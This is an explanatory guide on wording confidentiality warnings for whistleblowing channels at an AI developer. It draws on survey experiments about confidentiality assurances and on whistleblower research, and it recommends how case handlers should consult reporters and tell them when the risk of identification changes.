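Roberts and colleagues advise that assurances to reporters be realistic, "but not couched in terms that will stop them from proceeding". Transparency International gives much the same advice but cites their guide for it, so it isn't independent support.

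Whether a warning can avoid silencing reporters depends on whether its wording or the risk itself puts them off. An employee who is one of 400 people to receive a message can be told the true risk of being identified and feel reassured. The employee who argued in February for disclosing the incident and then attended the 3 March meeting is the first person her director would suspect. An accurate warning should lead some people in her position to decide against reporting. If it never did, they probably wouldn't have understood it.

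The advice is therefore sound for tone and order, but not for content. A case handler can leave out frightening detail and put each risk next to a step that reduces it, but he can't describe a high risk as a moderate one. If the risk itself deters the reporter, he has to try to lower it. Roberts and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a routine explanation isn't enough and that staff need reason to believe managers and coworkers will treat them well.

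### What survey researchers have found

Survey researchers have long had to tell people about confidentiality without scaring them away, and elaborate promises can backfire. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* (Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, 1990) reports three German experiments with harmless-sounding surveys. In the first, the researchers approached 159 students in a university canteen. Willingness to take part was highest when they didn't mention confidentiality and lowest when they gave a detailed assurance and a data protection leaflet.

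The second experiment, with 48 students, suggested why. Students who received the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions, and thought their answers were more likely to fall into the wrong hands. A one-sentence promise of anonymity did not have this effect.

For the third, the researchers wrote to 198 residents of a German town. Among those they could reach, 41.9% agreed to take part without the detailed assurance and 22.2% with it. But those who agreed after receiving the assurance leaflet were more likely to return the questionnaire. Overall, 16 of 62 people answered without the assurance and 12 of 63 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The leaflet may mainly have put off people who would have dropped out later.

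These topics were not sensitive, so a long promise of secrecy may have looked suspicious. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, von Thurn and Miller, 1995) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that stronger assurances made no difference to response overall, but produced a small, statistically significant increase when the questions were sensitive. A report of misconduct is sensitive, so a clear promise is more likely to help than to alarm the reporter.

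A change in American law later let researchers test less welcome news about confidentiality. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015 allowed the Department of Homeland Security to monitor federal computer systems. *Applying A Responsive Design Approach For Drafting A Pledge To Protect Information* (Bournazian, 2019) explains that this conflicted with the law behind some agencies' confidentiality pledges, so the agencies had to revise the pledges. *Civil Rights Coalition Comments on Changes to Census Bureau’s Confidentiality Pledge* objected that access by outsiders who had sworn no oath of secrecy could frighten disadvantaged and persecuted communities.

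*In an Era of Enhanced Cybersecurity* (2022) tested three new pledges on 4,122 school principals. One named the department, another mentioned "Federal employees and contractors", and the third cited only the law. Half of the pledges also described penalties for staff who disclosed data. Response rates didn't differ significantly, and the researchers preferred the most explicit version because it was the most accurate. However, the study didn't test the pledges on the people the civil rights groups were worried about.

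Readers may also have overlooked the change. Eggleston, Olmsted Hawala and Edgar (2017), in *Do They Read It?*, tracked the eyes of 30 volunteers and timed 1,067 people online. The volunteers read the pledge but didn't dwell on the new sentence. The online participants spent an average of about 31 seconds on the page, and no longer with a 94-word pledge than with a 73-word one. Eggleston and colleagues thought this was probably just long enough to skim the pledge, and that people may have relied on what they already believed.

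### When the letter states the risk

Couper, Singer and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, came closest to testing a warning about identification. In a web experiment, they analysed the answers of 4,603 people who had read invitations to imaginary surveys. Mentioning a one-in-ten risk of identification and describing the likely harm lowered people's stated willingness to take part, but sensitive topics lowered it far more, by nearly three points on a scale from 0 to 10.

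They then mailed a real questionnaire to a sample of 8,000 Americans, of whom 6,723 counted as having received it. Some letters gave the chance that someone would connect the person's name with their answers. Some also listed possible consequences, such as a partner discovering an affair. The table shows the share who returned the questionnaire.

| Chance of identification in the letter | No harms listed | Harms listed |
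|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| One in a million | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| Not mentioned | 28.6% | Not tested |

Couper and colleagues concluded that the list of harms made a difference but the stated risk by itself did not. However, the list cut returns by about eight points when the stated risk was one in ten, and by only about one point when it was one in a million. They don't report a test of that difference, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that one so large would seldom arise by chance. People seem to have taken the risk into account once they could picture what it meant for them. If so, some of those who didn't respond were making a sensible decision rather than panicking.

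Couper and colleagues advise against putting numerical risks in consent statements, because the risks are hard to estimate and people don't use them. But a reporter who learns that six people fit the details in her report can change the text, whereas a survey respondent who learns the risk can do little except refuse. People can take in a warning without acting on it. A later experiment in the same series, *Communicating disclosure risk in informed consent statements*, found that different wordings changed how people saw the risks and benefits but hardly changed their willingness to take part.

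The closest experiment on reporting itself tested a promise of protection from retaliation rather than a warning about risk. According to the magazine CFO, James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault asked 68 graduate auditing students how likely an auditor was to report a partner's misconduct to a hotline. Half read only a short description of an anonymous hotline. The other half also read that the firm forbade retaliation, with examples such as threats, harassment and job loss. On a scale from 1 to 9, the likelihood of reporting averaged 5.97 without the list of examples and 5.09 with it. The list also raised the perceived risk by about 25%.

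In a release from the American Accounting Association, Wainberg and Perreault say they want firms to keep the ban on retaliation and drop only the vivid list of reprisals. They also suggest publicising successful reports. A small AI developer should be careful with this, because the story may reveal who made the report.

### What carries over to an AI developer

A survey respondent can refuse without penalty and usually has little to fear from taking part. The evaluator might lose her job and, if she is on a work visa, her right to stay in the country, so a warning could affect her decision much more. But she has probably already thought about retaliation, so she may learn little from the warning. She also has a reason to use the channel, because she wants someone to run the missing test.

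Oelrich found that much the same factors influence hypothetical and real decisions to report, but to different degrees. By analogy, the survey results may show whether a notice makes people more or less likely to report, but not by how much. Many real reporters probably do skim notices, and vivid lists of harm probably frighten some of them. It would be rash to assume that a stated risk makes no difference to someone whose job is at stake.

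Fear of being identified can also change what people write. *North American Genetic Counselors' Perceptions of Identifiability From Demographic Questions on Surveys* (Ramdaney, Czerwinski and Ashfaq, 2026) reports a survey of 153 members of a small profession. About two-thirds had felt that their answers to demographic questions could identify them. Some 19% said they then changed or skipped answers, and 14% gave up on the survey. The true share who give up may be higher, since people who avoid surveys wouldn't have answered this one. A worried reporter might similarly leave out which test was skipped, so the case handler should tell her which details he needs.

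None of these experiments gave different warnings to people who had something real to report. An operator should look for such a test before relying on the survey results, and ask its hotline vendor whether it has run one. A large vendor could show visitors one of two accurate notices at random and count how many submit a report. To detect a fall in the share who report from 50% to 45%, it would need roughly 1,600 visitors for each notice. That is far more than one AI developer will see, but a small number for a vendor with thousands of clients. The vendor should keep only totals, because a record of each visit is the kind of trace reporters fear. It should also compare how many reports investigators later confirm under each notice, since a notice that mostly discourages weak reports does less damage.

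### Before the first text box

The warning has to come before the reporter writes anything. By the time she reaches a confirmation page, she has already submitted her report, and the case handler may have a duty to act on it. If the channel is one-way, she can't ask him to wait.

The model notices in the previous section each run to more than 200 words, which take about a minute to read with care. Since many people will give them less time than that, the form should open with a few sentences that can stand alone. For a pseudonymous channel, they could be:

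> We will not know your name, but people may guess it from what you write. If fewer than ten people know about this, that risk is high. Use your own device and network. You can ask us a question here before you report anything.

The full notice should follow on the same page, above the text box. If it is behind a link, fewer people will read it, and those who open it may leave another entry in a network log.

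Many reporters never see a reporting form. In the Australian research, 97% of public-interest whistleblowing was internal, mostly to supervisors and line managers. Yet 43.1% of agencies said staff authorised to receive reports had no training. A manager may hear the whole story before anyone mentions confidentiality. Managers need a sentence to use early in the conversation, such as "Before you give me names or dates, let me tell you who I would have to pass them to."

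### A conversation before she files anything

A reporter should be able to discuss the risk without first disclosing the facts that create it. Without naming the model or the test, she can tell the case handler that about six people know, that one of them objected openly, and that the evidence is in a restricted file. The handler can then tell her which risk band that suggests, what he would need to investigate, and which records he would have to request.

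A reporter can open a case containing only a question in a pseudonymous channel, or telephone a confidential channel without giving her name. Either way, the case handler must first explain what he would have to do if she told him something serious. If company rules require him to pass on every credible safety concern, the conversation is already a report, and she should know that before she describes the problem. An outside lawyer or adviser may be a better person to ask.

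Roberts and colleagues quote a manager who tells people at the start that their complaint may reach a point where it can't go further without identifying them. It helps to add what would happen at that point and whether the reporter could still stop.

### Checking that she has understood

The case handler will learn more by asking the reporter, "If your director heard about this tomorrow, who would he suspect?" than by asking, "Do you understand the risks?", because nearly everyone will say yes to the second question. If the reporter replies that he couldn't suspect anyone because the channel is anonymous, she hasn't understood that he can guess who made the report even if the people running the channel don't know.

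A web form can make the same point with an optional question, such as "Could your manager still work out that you reported this?", and show the right answer straight away. The vendor shouldn't store the reporter's response.

Nobody should ask a reporter to sign the warning. Hippler and colleagues describe a 1978 American study in which asking for written consent reduced participation, but varying the promise of confidentiality did not. A signed form also puts the reporter's name in the file, and it would protect the company better than it protects her.

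### Asking again before the report reaches new people

A reporter who agrees to let two people in compliance read her report hasn't agreed to let her director's colleagues read it. Roberts and colleagues include a second decision in their flow chart. After the reporter asks for protection, a manager assesses whether it is possible, and the reporter then decides whether to continue. They also recommend consulting her before any step that could identify her, and getting her consent wherever possible.

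An investigation at an AI developer may need several such decisions:

| Next step | Who may learn something about her | A less revealing way |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting a technical expert | The expert, who may recognise the project or the phrasing | Ask about the practice without showing the report |
| Requesting test logs | Whoever keeps the logs, and the head of evaluations | Request the logs of several releases |
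| Interviewing evaluators | Everyone interviewed, and anyone they tell | Interview a wider group, including her |
| Going to a regulator | The regulator, and the company if it is contacted | Ask the regulator first how it would approach the company |
| Thanking her in public | Everyone | Thank her privately |

The interviews need particular care because the case handler would identify the reporter if he questioned the other five evaluators but not her.

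Each request for a reporter's consent should state who will see what, what they might work out from it, and what will happen if she refuses. A case handler who intends to go ahead whatever she answers should tell her what he is going to do and when, so that she has time to see a lawyer, rather than ask for her consent. If she is using a pseudonymous channel and doesn't reply, he shouldn't treat her silence as agreement. Once the deadline passes, he should take the least revealing step that still moves the inquiry forward.

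### When the risk changes

The risk to the reporter may grow after she has accepted it. Two of the six evaluators may turn out to have been on leave, the head of evaluations may learn the date of the report, or the company may start searching for its source. Each of these makes her more likely to be identified, even though the people running the channel have kept their promises, and they need to tell her as urgently as they would tell her about a leak.

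The case handler should write to her the same day if he can, and say what he doesn't yet know. If he waits until he is certain, she may lose days when she could still do something useful. A first message might read, "Someone outside compliance may have seen your report. We don't know yet whether your name was visible. We have closed access to the file and will write again tomorrow by noon." He should send it by the route she chose, never to her work email.

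A reporter may want to save copies of her past performance reviews, as far as her contract allows, or ask a lawyer whether to identify herself before her manager acts. If the case handler thinks colleagues suspect the wrong person, he should watch for retaliation against that person too, though he can't clear them without narrowing the list of possible reporters.

Roberts and colleagues treat confidentiality as temporary protection, and advise organisations to use the early period to plan how they will support the reporter when it ends. They also found that confidentiality did not emerge as a factor in whether agencies mistreated whistleblowers, probably because in many cases it wasn't possible or didn't last. A channel that focuses only on secrecy may have no way to help a reporter once someone guesses who she is.

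### Signs that the warning isn't working

The clearest sign of a problem is a reporter who is surprised to learn who knew about the report. Some people in the Australian interviews believed that management had breached their confidentiality, but Roberts and colleagues thought they might have expected more confidentiality than anyone could deliver. Before closing a case, the handler can ask, "Did anyone learn about your report whom you didn't expect?" If the answer is yes, the handler should find out whether someone leaked the information or the notice failed to mention that person. A leak calls for an investigation, and an omission calls for a new notice.

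Reports abandoned at the notice are hard to interpret because someone who leaves may have given up, gone to switch to her own laptop, or decided to see a lawyer first. A sudden rise in abandoned reports after the notice is reworded still deserves attention, as does a run of reports with too little detail to investigate. If nobody ever leaves, people may not be reading the notice. An operator can count visits and submissions as monthly totals, but a small company will have too few of either to learn much.

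An operator can test the warning by asking a dozen randomly chosen employees whether the people running the channel would know their name, whether those people could reply to them, and who would read their report first. If employees call a channel with a case code "completely anonymous", or think that nobody learns their name through a confidential one, the warning has failed, even if nobody has needed it yet. The operator should put the same questions to managers and case handlers, because a reporter may hear their answers before reading any notice.
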